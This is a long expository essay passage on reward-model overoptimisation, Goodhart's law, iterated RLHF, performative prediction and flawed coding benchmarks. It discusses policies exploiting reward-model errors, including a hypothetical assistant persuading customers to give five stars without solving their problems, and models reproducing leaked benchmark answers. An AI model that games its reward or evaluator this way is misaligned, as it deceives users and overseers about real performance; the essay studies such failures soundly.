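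*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies a similar weakness in current practice. Developers usually judge a reward model indirectly, by training a language model with it and asking people what they think of the outputs. But human approval was also the training signal, so training failures and evaluation failures will be correlated.

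### An evaluator that wins the test and loses the search

Some criterion error remains even when evaluators are tested against the goal itself. Evaluator A has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, but it also overrates one item in 1,000 by 10 points, where a point is one standard deviation of the goal. Evaluator B has noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 and does not have this fault. A correlates with the goal at 0.92 and B at 0.86. A ranks 90.6 per cent of random pairs of items correctly, and B ranks 82.8 per cent correctly.

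The table gives the average goal value of the option that each evaluator picks.

| Options searched | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.46 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| 1,000 | 1.31 | 2.78 |
| 10,000 | 1.44 | 3.30 |
| 100,000 | 2.40 | 3.76 |

A is better up to about 110 options. Beyond that, the search is increasingly likely to find an overrated item, which it then almost always selects. As in the earlier chain with a fixed fault, A's results recover slowly once the search finds several such items, but they remain much worse than B's.

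A larger test makes the company more likely to choose A. About one in twenty samples of 50 items contains an overrated item. When one does, A's measured correlation drops to around 0.6 and the company chooses B, so test noise occasionally keeps a bad criterion from leading it to A. With 10,000 items, the measured correlations are close to 0.92 for A and 0.86 for B, and the company almost always chooses A.

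The example also separates average error from *regret*, the loss from optimising a proxy instead of the goal. A has the lower average squared error, 0.19 against B's 0.36. But choosing by A from 10,000 options loses 63 per cent of the goal value that a perfect evaluator would have secured, while choosing by B loses only 14 per cent. Fluri and colleagues make the general point in the subtitle of their 2024 paper on learned reward functions, which is that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

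### The pressure applied by the test

Pairwise accuracy measures performance under extremely weak optimisation. Ranking a pair correctly means picking the better of two options, so pairwise accuracy describes best-of-n sampling with n = 2. Measured by KL divergence, this applies 0.19 nats of optimisation (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit), while choosing the best of 10,000 options applies 8.2 nats. A correlation over random items involves no selection.

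Testing evaluators under weak pressure does no harm if they rank in the same order under strong pressure. If every evaluator has independent bell-shaped noise, for example, the one with the highest correlation is best for every n. Criterion error can occur only if the evaluators' Vₙ curves cross between the pressure of the test and the pressure of use. The location of the crossing matters because a company that only ever chose from ten answers would be right to prefer A.

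The company could test at full pressure without labelling 10,000 items. It would draw 50 batches of 10,000 options, use each evaluator to pick a winner from every batch, and pay experts to label only the winners. With 50 labels per evaluator, the measured gap between A and B would be about 1.9, give or take 0.1.

This works for best-of-n sampling because scoring takes little compute. With reinforcement learning, the company would have to train a separate assistant for every candidate evaluator. *Open Problems* calls this indirect evaluation "inherently expensive and noisy", and warns that the result may depend on details of the training method. Experts may also find the winners harder to judge than ordinary answers, because the search favours answers that look good.

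### How far real reward models can be pushed

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured Vₙ for real reward models, using the gold-standard design described earlier. Their gold standard was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

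Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score then followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

with different constants for each method and reward model. α describes the early gains and β the decline. The team settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, so this part of the fit was a real prediction.

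For best-of-n, the formula puts the peak at d = α/(2β) and the return to the starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 1,000 samples, the whole gain would disappear only after about fifty billion. For reinforcement learning, going from the peak to zero gain multiplies the divergence by about 7.4. These are extrapolations, but they suggest that overshooting the peak a little usually does little harm. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

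Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so they withstood optimisation better. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to train on, reward models of every size did barely better than chance on held-out pairs. The team also found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data. Held-out loss is a meta-metric, so this counts in favour of choosing evaluators by testing them, at least among reward models of one family trained on labels from one source.

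The earlier calculations showed that independent, normally distributed noise cannot make the gold score fall. The team attributed most of the fall to answers unlike those the reward models were trained on. The policy's size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a better position, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

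The main limitation is that the gold standard was itself a model, so the set-up could not capture any gap between its labels and what people intend. The synthetic results may also fail to transfer because reward models' errors are correlated. If the gold model scored friendly answers too highly and its proxies learned to do the same, the curves would show friendlier answers as improvements.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) kept this design, again using a model in place of people. Its gold standard was how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. The paper studied methods that train a language model on preference data without a separate reward model, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted them too, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

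### Accuracy bought with more data

Gao's team had no clean formula for the effect of extra preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simplified setting in which answers have independent bell-shaped gold rewards with standard deviation σ. An optimiser that has seen M comparisons and may move K nats from its starting point can gain at most

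$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit holds however one turns the comparisons into a reward model. The second term in the minimum is there because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the data contain no information about any others. Once K exceeds that term, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may chase errors in the proxy.

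Because of the logarithm, adding data increases the achievable gain only slowly. When comparisons are the bottleneck, doubling that gain requires raising the effective number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, which they trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, so it is more certain that the growth is slow than exactly what shape it takes. They also used the gold model to locate each peak, which a company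 without access to the goal could not do.

### How well accuracy predicts the result

A reward model's accuracy on a test set carries some information about how well a language model trained with it will perform, so companies have reason to consider most of these refinements rather than switch to another meta-metric. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, trained language models with four reward models of about 7 billion parameters each. On a mixed test set, the reward models' accuracies were 46.3, 70.2, 72.0 and 78.2 per cent. The resulting language models scored −8.5, −8.2, −7.7 and −7.5 respectively, so scores rose with accuracy. On prompts about helpfulness, however, the most accurate reward model produced only the second-best result. The study also covers only four reward models, one of which did worse than random guessing.

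In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the gold standard for the other nine. Across the 90 pairs, accuracy and the quality of the optimised model had a rank correlation of 0.75 under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 under PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. Reward models with similar accuracy could still give quite different results. Randomly flipped labels are also a fairly benign source of error, so accuracy may predict less when reward models differ in their systematic mistakes.

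Wen and colleagues worked out what accuracy would predict if the proxy were the goal plus independent bell-shaped noise. They solved the equation numerically, but it has a simple closed form. If a is the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, its correlation with the goal is

$$\rho = \sin\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big),$$

and the share ρ² of any gain in its score is real. A reward model with 75 per cent accuracy would thus have a correlation of 0.71, and half of the apparent gain would be genuine. Under this assumption, accuracy settles everything. The experiments produced outliers, and for some gold models the gold score fell noticeably under optimisation, which the formula rules out.

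In another experiment, they sorted answers by gold score and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy predicted the results of best-of-n sampling better when the test compared middling answers with poor ones. For PPO, which optimised more aggressively, accuracy was more predictive when the test compared top answers with middling ones. So the most useful test cases came from the range of answers that the optimiser would reach.

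The test's subject matter also affected how well it predicted results. Under best-of-n, accuracy on coding prompts had a rank correlation of 0.72 with results on coding prompts but only 0.24 with results on mathematics. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for overall accuracy slightly, from about 0.64 to 0.66 under best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 under PPO.

### Perfect accuracy and slow learning

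An evaluator can also fail by giving answers scores that are too similar for the optimiser to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that reinforcement learning needs *reward variance*, a spread in the scores of the answers that the language model is likely to produce. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give nearly the same score to all the likely ones. The training objective is then almost flat. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time about ten times longer.

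Razin and colleagues demonstrated this with a language model of 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong existing reward model as the ground truth. They made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. This reward model improved the language model more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of the language model's own answers correctly. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), an imperfect proxy did better than the ground truth.

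After one epoch, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. Razin and colleagues point out that the negative correlation is partly due to the deliberately squeezed model. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. With longer training, results with the proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes declined.

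Here too, the curves for different evaluators cross, but the less accurate evaluator gives better results under weak optimisation. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. For reinforcement learning, the best reward model may depend on the language model being trained. Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models, whose scores on the benchmark RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and found that the best one differed between language models.

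*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which answers gain probability during training and shows that a reward model's mistakes can sometimes help. A mediocre answer that the model being trained already gives often can attract so much probability that learning stalls around it. A support assistant might get stuck telling everyone to restart the router, which helps some customers. A reward model that underrates this answer can help the assistant move on to better ones. For the same reason, partial credit for half-right answers can slow learning when they are much easier for the model to produce than fully right ones.

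Shang and colleagues also prove a result that qualifies the comparison between A and B. Wrong scores on answers that the starting model rarely gives have little effect on policy-gradient training if the training is short. Best-of-n sampling lacks this protection because it selects an overrated answer whenever one appears. But the guarantee is narrow, since the maximum probability that the starting model may give these answers shrinks exponentially with training time. With the other constants in the theorem at plausible values (features of length 1, one unit of time, the largest possible scoring error and a 1 per cent tolerance), the guarantee covers only faults rarer than about one in two million, which excludes a fault that occurs once in a thousand answers.

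They used the analysis to build versions of accuracy that weight each mistake by the harm it is likely to do. Across several datasets and three families of models, these usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was still sometimes weak. *RewardBench 2* (2025) is similarly cautious about its own scores, which it treats as a good guide for best-of-n sampling but says are necessary, not sufficient, for reinforcement learning. It advises developers to train their own reward model using the recipe of the top-ranked one, rather than use the top-ranked model itself. This is sensible, but it means the benchmark no longer selects the evaluator that the developer will use.

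### What held-out data can control

Machine-learning researchers have long known about the optimiser's curse and can control it. Gavin Cawley and Nicola Talbot showed in 2010 that developers can overfit the criterion they use to choose between models, just as they can overfit the training data. The remedy is to treat the choice as part of training and measure the winner on data that wasn't used to choose it. In the example with 100 equal evaluators, the winner would score about 0.6 on average on a fresh set of 50 items, instead of the inflated 0.79.

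Competitions pose a harder problem, because entrants see their scores and adjust their next submission. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's 2015 *Ladder* leaderboard announces a new best score only if a submission beats the old one by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Entrants therefore learn little from small fluctuations and cannot easily exploit them. Blum and Hardt proved that the leaderboard's error grows very slowly with the number of submissions.

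A general bound by Daniel Russo and James Zou explains why such methods work. Aouad and colleagues trace the square root in their own formula to this line of research. If the estimates have bell-shaped errors with standard deviation s, and the choice depends on those estimates through at most I nats of information, the winner's expected exaggeration is at most

$$s\sqrt{2I}.$$

Choosing among 100 evaluators conveys at most ln 100 = 4.6 nats, which gives a limit of 3.03 standard deviations, not far above the true value of 2.51. Even if a company tested a million evaluators on 5,000 items each, and all had a true score of 0.6, the winner would appear to score at most about 0.65. A company can therefore solve the problem of test noise with enough data and some discipline.

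All these results assume that the test items come from the same distribution as the cases in which the evaluator will be used. This is reasonable in a competition to label photographs, because entrants cannot alter the photographs. It fails for a reward model, which the company uses to change what the assistant writes. If D is the distribution of answers before optimisation, a held-out test estimates the error on D, but the company needs the error on D_E, a distribution that depends on the evaluator it chose. Wang, Tian and colleagues note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that D_E tends to favour outputs that were scarce in the evaluator's training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* classes ordinary overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. Held-out data address this special case, but not the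 shift from D to D_E.

For best-of-n sampling, one can calculate how much of the guarantee remains. Choosing the best of n answers makes any set of answers at most n times as likely as before. If a reward model badly overrates a fraction δ of ordinary answers, at most a fraction nδ of the chosen answers will be badly overrated. With n = 10 and δ = 0.001, the bound is 1 per cent, so an ordinary test remains informative. With n = 10,000 and the same δ, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

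To be 95 per cent confident that δ is below some level, a company has to check about 3/δ random answers and find no such fault. If it wants at most 5 per cent of its chosen answers to be badly overrated, it needs about 600 fault-free answers for n = 10 and 600,000 for n = 10,000. The results on heavy-tailed rewards showed that reinforcement learning has no comparable limit on how much more likely a rare answer can become.

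Fresh answers from D_E would restore the assumption. To get them, the company must first train an assistant against the evaluator in question, then sample answers from the optimised assistant and label them. It needs a separate sample for each candidate evaluator.

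## Replacing a gamed metric again and again

After a company labels fresh answers from its optimised assistant, it usually retrains the reward model on them and optimises the assistant again. The new reward model also has faults, so the company may have to repeat the process many times. Errors can then pass from one round to the next as well as from one level to the next. Public officials faced this problem long before machine learning.

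### The rat bounty in Hanoi

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) recounts how French colonial officials in Hanoi, fearing an outbreak of bubonic plague, began paying rat catchers for every dead rat in the spring of 1902. Deliveries grew exponentially, but the rats underground seemed as numerous as before. The heaps of corpses became a nuisance, so the officials switched to paying one cent per tail and opened the offer to everyone in the city. People soon noticed live rats without tails, which the catchers had perhaps spared so that they would breed. Some residents farmed rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, they released the animals, and the city had more rats than ever.

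The officials changed the metric from rat corpses to rat tails because corpses were unpleasant to store. The new metric was easier to game, since a tail does not prove that a rat has died. This replacement was not recursive by the test proposed earlier, because the officials did not design the second metric around the failure of the first.

### The proxy treadmill

John and colleagues describe a longer-running pattern, which the biologists Dakota McCoy and David Haig named the *proxy treadmill* in 2020. A regulator rewards agents according to a proxy, and the agents find an easier way to produce it. The regulator then demands more of the proxy or changes it, and the agents look for another easier way. John and colleagues expect such a system to be unstable because the agents never stop searching. They also expect *escalation*, in which agents produce more and more of the same proxy, and *elaboration*,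 in which the regulator keeps modifying its proxies and adding new ones.

This can happen without anyone cheating on purpose. In early pregnancy, the mother's body once used luteinising hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a hormone that mimics it, and over several rounds mothers came to require more of the signal and embryos came to produce enormous amounts of it. Mutations also made the mimic stay in the blood longer, which is a case of elaboration.

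A regulator can struggle to abandon a proxy that has lost most of its value. Princeton University tried to halt grade inflation, but no other university followed and students began to rank Princeton lower, so it dropped the policy. A poor proxy may also be so much cheaper than a good one that the regulator is right to keep it.

### Escalation without loss of information

Escalation is not always a Goodhart effect. If a proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal and every agent learns a trick that adds ten points, the correlation stays at 0.9 and the regulator only has to raise the pass mark. If the gains instead vary between agents, are unrelated to the goal and have the same standard deviation as the goal, the correlation falls to 0.67. On a scale with a maximum, even a uniform gain can lower the correlation, because many agents reach the top grade and the proxy no longer distinguishes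 between them.

Biologists disagree about how often signals stay reliable. In classic models of animal signalling, costly signals can remain stable, whereas the treadmill account predicts that they will break down repeatedly. *The determinants of proxy treadmilling in evolutionary models of reliable signals* (Harris, 2024), a commentary on the article by John and colleagues, attributes the contrast to the models' assumptions about the effects of Goodhart's law. It sorts the models by those assumptions to identify where a treadmill should appear.

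A toy model (not one of Harris's) shows how much one assumption can matter. An animal of quality q gains s from a signal of strength s and loses s²/(2q) by producing it, so better animals lose less from the same signal. Its best choice is s = q, which reveals its quality exactly. If a mutation halves the loss for everyone, the best choice becomes s = 2q. Signals double in strength but are as informative as before. If the mutation instead makes the loss s²/2 for every animal, they all choose s = 1 and the signal reveals nothing about quality.

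So a treadmill depends on tricks that bad agents can use as easily as good ones. A friendly tone is such a trick, since it takes no more effort for an assistant that cannot fix the customer's router than for one that can.

### When retraining settles down

Machine-learning theory has an exact condition under which this kind of loop settles. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions change the data they are meant to predict. For example, a bank that charges a high interest rate to a borrower it considers risky makes that borrower more likely to default. Gaming is a special case, in which applicants alter their recorded features to get a better score.

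Let θ stand for the parameters of the deployed model, D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people respond to it, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a data point z. Each round of retraining finds the best model for the data that the last model produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \underset{\theta}{\operatorname{arg\,min}}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

The result depends on three constants. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the parameters move by one unit. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. The curvature γ measures how firmly the loss pins down the best model, and it has to be above zero. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. The process therefore converges to a single point whenever

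$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the deployed model. If each round multiplies the remaining distance to the end point by 0.5, ten rounds shrink it about a thousandfold, while at 0.9 it takes 22 rounds to shrink it tenfold. The end point is *stable*, which means retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that exact convergence would take infinitely many rounds, so practitioners stop once the updates are small.

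If any of the conditions fails, the loop may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model predicts a single number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. If the model predicts 1, the outcome is 0, so retraining changes the prediction to 0, and the outcome becomes 1. Each new model fits the previous round's data perfectly, but its squared error on the outcome it produces is always 1, the largest possible. A model that always predicted one half would have a squared error of 0.25.

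The theorem assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but agents who game one metric after another accumulate tricks. If a bank went back to its first model, its applicants would have learned a great deal since that model's release. The theorem also fixes the number of parameters, so it does not describe a regulator that keeps adding new criteria.

### A stable point can be the worst one

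Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show that retraining can converge smoothly on the worst available model. In their example, deploying θ moves every data point to z = εθ, and the loss is

$$\ell(z;\theta) = -\beta\theta z + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2.$$

Setting the slope to zero shows that retraining turns θ into (εβ/γ)θ. Substituting z = εθ gives the model's loss on its own data, (γ/2 − εβ)θ².

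Suppose β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75 and θ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Starting from θ = 1, retraining gives 0.75, then 0.56, and approaches 0. The loss rises from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08 and approaches 0, the highest loss that any allowed model can have. Each retrained model is the best possible response to the data it is trained on, but the loss still rises every round. In this example, the loss rises in this way whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, a range in which retraining is still guaranteed to converge.

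Perdomo and colleagues prove an upper bound, proportional to ε, on the distance between stable and optimal models. The bound is therefore useful when the data barely react. Here it is 1.5, but every allowed model is within 1 of the stable point, so, as Miller and colleagues note, the bound rules nothing out.

Even the optimal reward model might be useless to the support company. If the assistant persuades every customer to give five stars, a model that always predicts five stars makes no errors, so it is both stable and optimal even if the assistant hasn't solved anyone's problem.

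### Four rounds of retraining

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the loop four times on real language models, again using the gold-standard design. In each round, the current language model (410 million parameters) answered each of 1,000 prompts twice. A gold model (7 billion parameters) picked the better answer in each pair. The team trained a new reward model (70 or 160 million parameters) on these choices, then optimised the language model against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

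The team varied what carried over from one round to the next:

- *Comparisons*: the reward model learned from the latest round only, from all rounds so far, or from a sample of all rounds with a constant total size.
- *Reward models*: the language model optimised the latest one, the average or the minimum of all their scores, or a single model with averaged parameters.
- *Language model*: each round started from the original model, from the last optimised one, or from a point between the two.

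Over-optimisation generally shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the language model was more than about 200 nats of KL divergence from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed above zero at such distances with every way of combining the comparisons, as long as the language model restarted from the original each round. Pooling all the comparisons worked best. For most methods the gains flattened after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four with every method the team tried.

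Pooling also gives the reward model more data, about 4,000 comparisons by the last round instead of 1,000, which probably explains some of pooling's advantage. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also improved, so fresh labels on the optimised model's answers help even when the amount of data stays the same.

The language model's starting point in each round made a large difference. When each round continued from the last optimised model, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even with a new reward model. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the model's outputs becoming less varied after long optimisation. Starting from a point between the optimised model and the original gave steady improvement on average, but could not recover the runs that had gone most badly wrong. Replacing the metric therefore did not undo the damage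 to the optimised model. Restarting from the original removes that damage, but also discards any useful progress from the last round.

Wolf and colleagues observe that the condition from performative prediction generally fails in this setting, because a small change in the reward model can lead reinforcement learning to a very different policy. The errors were therefore not guaranteed to shrink, but they did over four rounds. As in the one-round experiments, though, the gold model provided both the labels and the evaluation, so no exploit could make the two differ.

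### A policy that shapes its next reward model

A 2026 follow-up is more pessimistic about the loop. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, start from the fact that the policy's answers become the next reward model's training data. A policy that took this into account would maximise an effective reward,

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\; I(x,y)\rangle,$$

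where r is the current reward for answer y to prompt x. The influence I measures how the reward model's parameters would shift if its training data contained slightly more of this answer. The vector ḡ is the direction of shift that would most increase the policy's average reward.

If the reward model learns by minimising squared error, the second term becomes (U − r) multiplied by a factor that depends on the prompt and answer, where U is the answer's true value and r is the reward model's score for it. The factor is positive when raising the answer's score would also raise the policy's average reward. In that case, the term reduces the policy's incentive to give an overrated answer, with r above U, because the next round of labels will correct the score.

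Standard training leaves this term out, so the policy learns to produce whatever the current reward model overrates. Gauthier and colleagues argue that retraining the reward model on the resulting answers can reinforce the errors the policy exploited. They call this *alignment collapse*. In their small-scale tests, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true values. They restore the missing term as a penalty during training, and report that this prevented collapse in simulated environments and with a language model of about one billion parameters.

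These findings are compatible with those of Wolf and colleagues, who got better results with larger reward models and whose most robust method kept the old comparisons. The theory also assumes that each data set determines a single best reward model, which is not true of neural networks in general. Because the correction depends on U, a company that used customers' ratings as labels would still reward answers that customers overrate.

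### Fewer faults that are harder to find

The forum comment that used the phrase "recursive Goodhart" predicted that each repair would leave smaller but subtler errors. Some of this would happen even if the assistant never reacted to the repairs. Suppose a reward model has 100 faults, 50 obvious and 50 obscure. A review has a 90 per cent chance of finding each obvious fault and a 10 per cent chance of finding each obscure one. The company removes the faults it finds and then reviews the model again.

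| Review | Faults beforehand | Faults found | Average chance of finding a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Second | 50 | 9 | 18% |
| Third | 41 | 4.5 | 11% |
| Fourth | 36.5 | 3.7 | 10% |

The faults become fewer and harder to find simply because the obvious ones are removed first. The company might also overestimate its progress if it relies on its records. Between the first review and the third, the number of faults found falls by 91 per cent, but the number present falls by only 59 per cent.

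A stronger version of the conjecture holds that closing an easy exploit drives the optimiser to an obscure one it would not otherwise have used. Wang and colleagues propose a related hypothesis, that stronger optimisation pushes a policy towards changes the evaluator cannot detect. To test the stronger version, researchers could train two copies of an assistant from the same starting point, one against the repaired reward model and one against the unrepaired one. Judges who did not rely on the company's usual checks would then look for faults in both copies. If repairs only remove the obvious faults, both copies should have about the same number of obscure ones. If the stronger version is right, the copy trained against the repaired model should have more.

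No published experiment of this kind seems to exist. The nearest evidence comes from Wolf and colleagues, who compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold rewards as well as the averages. In every round, the mismatch between the distributions grew again late in training, and the averages did not reveal all of it. That supports the idea that simple checks miss some of the remaining error. But the mismatch grew fastest in the first round, whereas under the conjecture we would expect more hidden error after several repairs.

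*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a case in which the exploits did not become subtler. Its experiments moved from single replies to whole conversations, so that the reward model had access to the policy's earlier replies and might have penalised repetition, such as starting with "Okay". The policy could still game the reward model easily, and it used the same patterns as before. Optimisation creates no pressure towards subtler exploits while crude ones still earn high reward.

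### The succession of coding benchmarks

Developers of AI systems have replaced their main coding benchmark more than once. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a reported bug from a public Python project and runs hidden tests on the model's fix. Some of the tests rejected correct fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewers for each. It kept 500 and released them as SWE-bench Verified, which soon became a standard measure of progress.

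OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the problem never mentioned. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features not mentioned in the description.

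That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6 per cent. The best published score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, so the slowdown may have had as much to do with the tests as with the models. (The audit examined problems that a model often failed, so its fault rate does not apply to the other 362.)

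OpenAI also found that the problems had leaked into training data. It used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each of the three reproduced details of some original fixes or problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter from the software's later release notes. The hidden tests required that parameter, although the problem description did not.

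Faulty tests lower scores and leaks raise them, so a total score can look plausible while both errors are large. Neither error requires anyone to optimise the score. The tests were faulty before anyone ran a model on them, and developers train on public code whether or not it appears in a benchmark. It would be gaming if a developer trained on the problems to score well, or if a model learned to pass the tests without fixing the bug, but OpenAI presents no evidence of either. The nearest thing to a Goodhart effect is that a popular benchmark attracts discussion, which puts more of its answers online.

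Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro. The same questioning turned up fewer and milder leaks on Pro, and no complete fix. This succession does pass the test for recursion, since OpenAI designed Verified to avoid the original's faulty tests and chose Pro largely because Verified had leaked.

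It also resembles the filter in the table. In 2024, three reviewers per problem removed the more obvious faults. The rest were found only when at least six engineers examined problems that a strong model kept failing. The two reviews differed in too many ways to show that the later faults were harder to find. OpenAI reportedly withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026, about five months after making it. A treadmill would produce such short-lived replacements, but so would a series of benchmarks that each had faulty tests or leaked answers from the start.

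## Whether the top of a hierarchy can discipline the levels below

Most people who choose metrics answer to someone. A company that keeps picking bad reward models will lose customers, and if it loses enough, it will close. If this pressure works, errors can't grow without limit, however many levels are below it. This is probably the best argument against a runaway recursive effect.

### The proxy cascade

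John and colleagues argue that a constraint at the top of a nested hierarchy limits proxy failure at every level below, which they call a *proxy cascade*. In their example, a firm's managers want profit and judge the sales department by its revenue. The department therefore aims at revenue and judges its salespeople by how many telephone calls they make, so the salespeople aim at calls. Each level's proxy becomes the goal of the level below, so revenue and calls form a proxy chain with profit at the top. The constraint on the firm is that it has to survive in a market.

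Suppose the department inflates its revenue with an accounting trick. Reported revenue rises but profit does not, and if the gap becomes large enough the firm may go bankrupt, so the managers have a reason to police the department's figures. Now suppose the salespeople cut their calls short to fit more in, and lose sales as a result. Revenue falls, which gives the department a reason to change how it judges them. If the department does nothing, profit falls too, and the firm may again go bankrupt.

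According to John and colleagues, the pressure to game persists at every level of a firm, even when the firm competes in a market. They expect only a "noisy self-organization" that lets the firm as a whole pursue profit. They contrast this with an apocryphal story about a Soviet nail factory, which had no market above it. When planners rewarded the number of nails, the factory made millions of flimsy ones, and when they rewarded weight, it made a single enormous nail.

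The argument needs further premises. The market responds to the firm's total profit, so it limits total waste but not the gaming in any one department. A firm that earns £10 million a year can lose £1 million through badly made calls and still look healthy. If its competitors lose as much, it is at no disadvantage. The department's motive to fix the calls also depends on accurate revenue figures. Once the department can inflate revenue with an accounting trick, lost sales no longer hurt it, so the trick removes its motive to fix the calls and leaves only the threat of bankruptcy.

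Wells Fargo, an American bank that John and colleagues mention elsewhere in the paper, shows that a firm can stay profitable for years despite gaming by its staff. Employees under pressure to sell more products opened accounts for customers without their knowledge. Journalists and public authorities exposed the practice before the market did.

John and colleagues allow for such cases by saying that persistent proxy failure may indicate *slack*, or weak pressure against it. That is reasonable, but it makes the cascade hard to test, because one can credit pressure from above whenever gaming stops and blame slack whenever it doesn't. A fair test would measure slack separately from gaming, for example by the share of firms in an industry that close each year, and then check whether gaming is rarer where more firms close.

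### Slow selection on real outcomes

Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* gives a more general version of the argument. Many systems learn at two levels. The inner level learns quickly but may pursue the wrong thing. The outer level is slow and wasteful, but it selects among inner learners by real outcomes, such as death, bankruptcy or a lost match, and so limits how far they can stray.

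The inner level is necessary because real outcomes contain little information. Gwern imagines running a business in which the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. After billions of decisions, the owner receives one bit and cannot tell which decisions mattered. Finding one faulty metric among 1,000 equally likely candidates takes about ten bits, so it requires the outcomes of at least ten firms. If nine firms in ten survive, each outcome provides less than half a bit on average, and the minimum rises to about 22 firms.

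Reinforcement learning has the same trade-off. In a comparison Gwern cites, methods that trace a result back through a neural network needed between a third and a tenth as many samples as an evolutionary method that used only final scores. PILCO, which also learns a model of its surroundings, can solve a simple balancing task in about ten attempts, while standard methods may struggle to solve it in 10,000. But PILCO needs too much computation to be used on much harder tasks.

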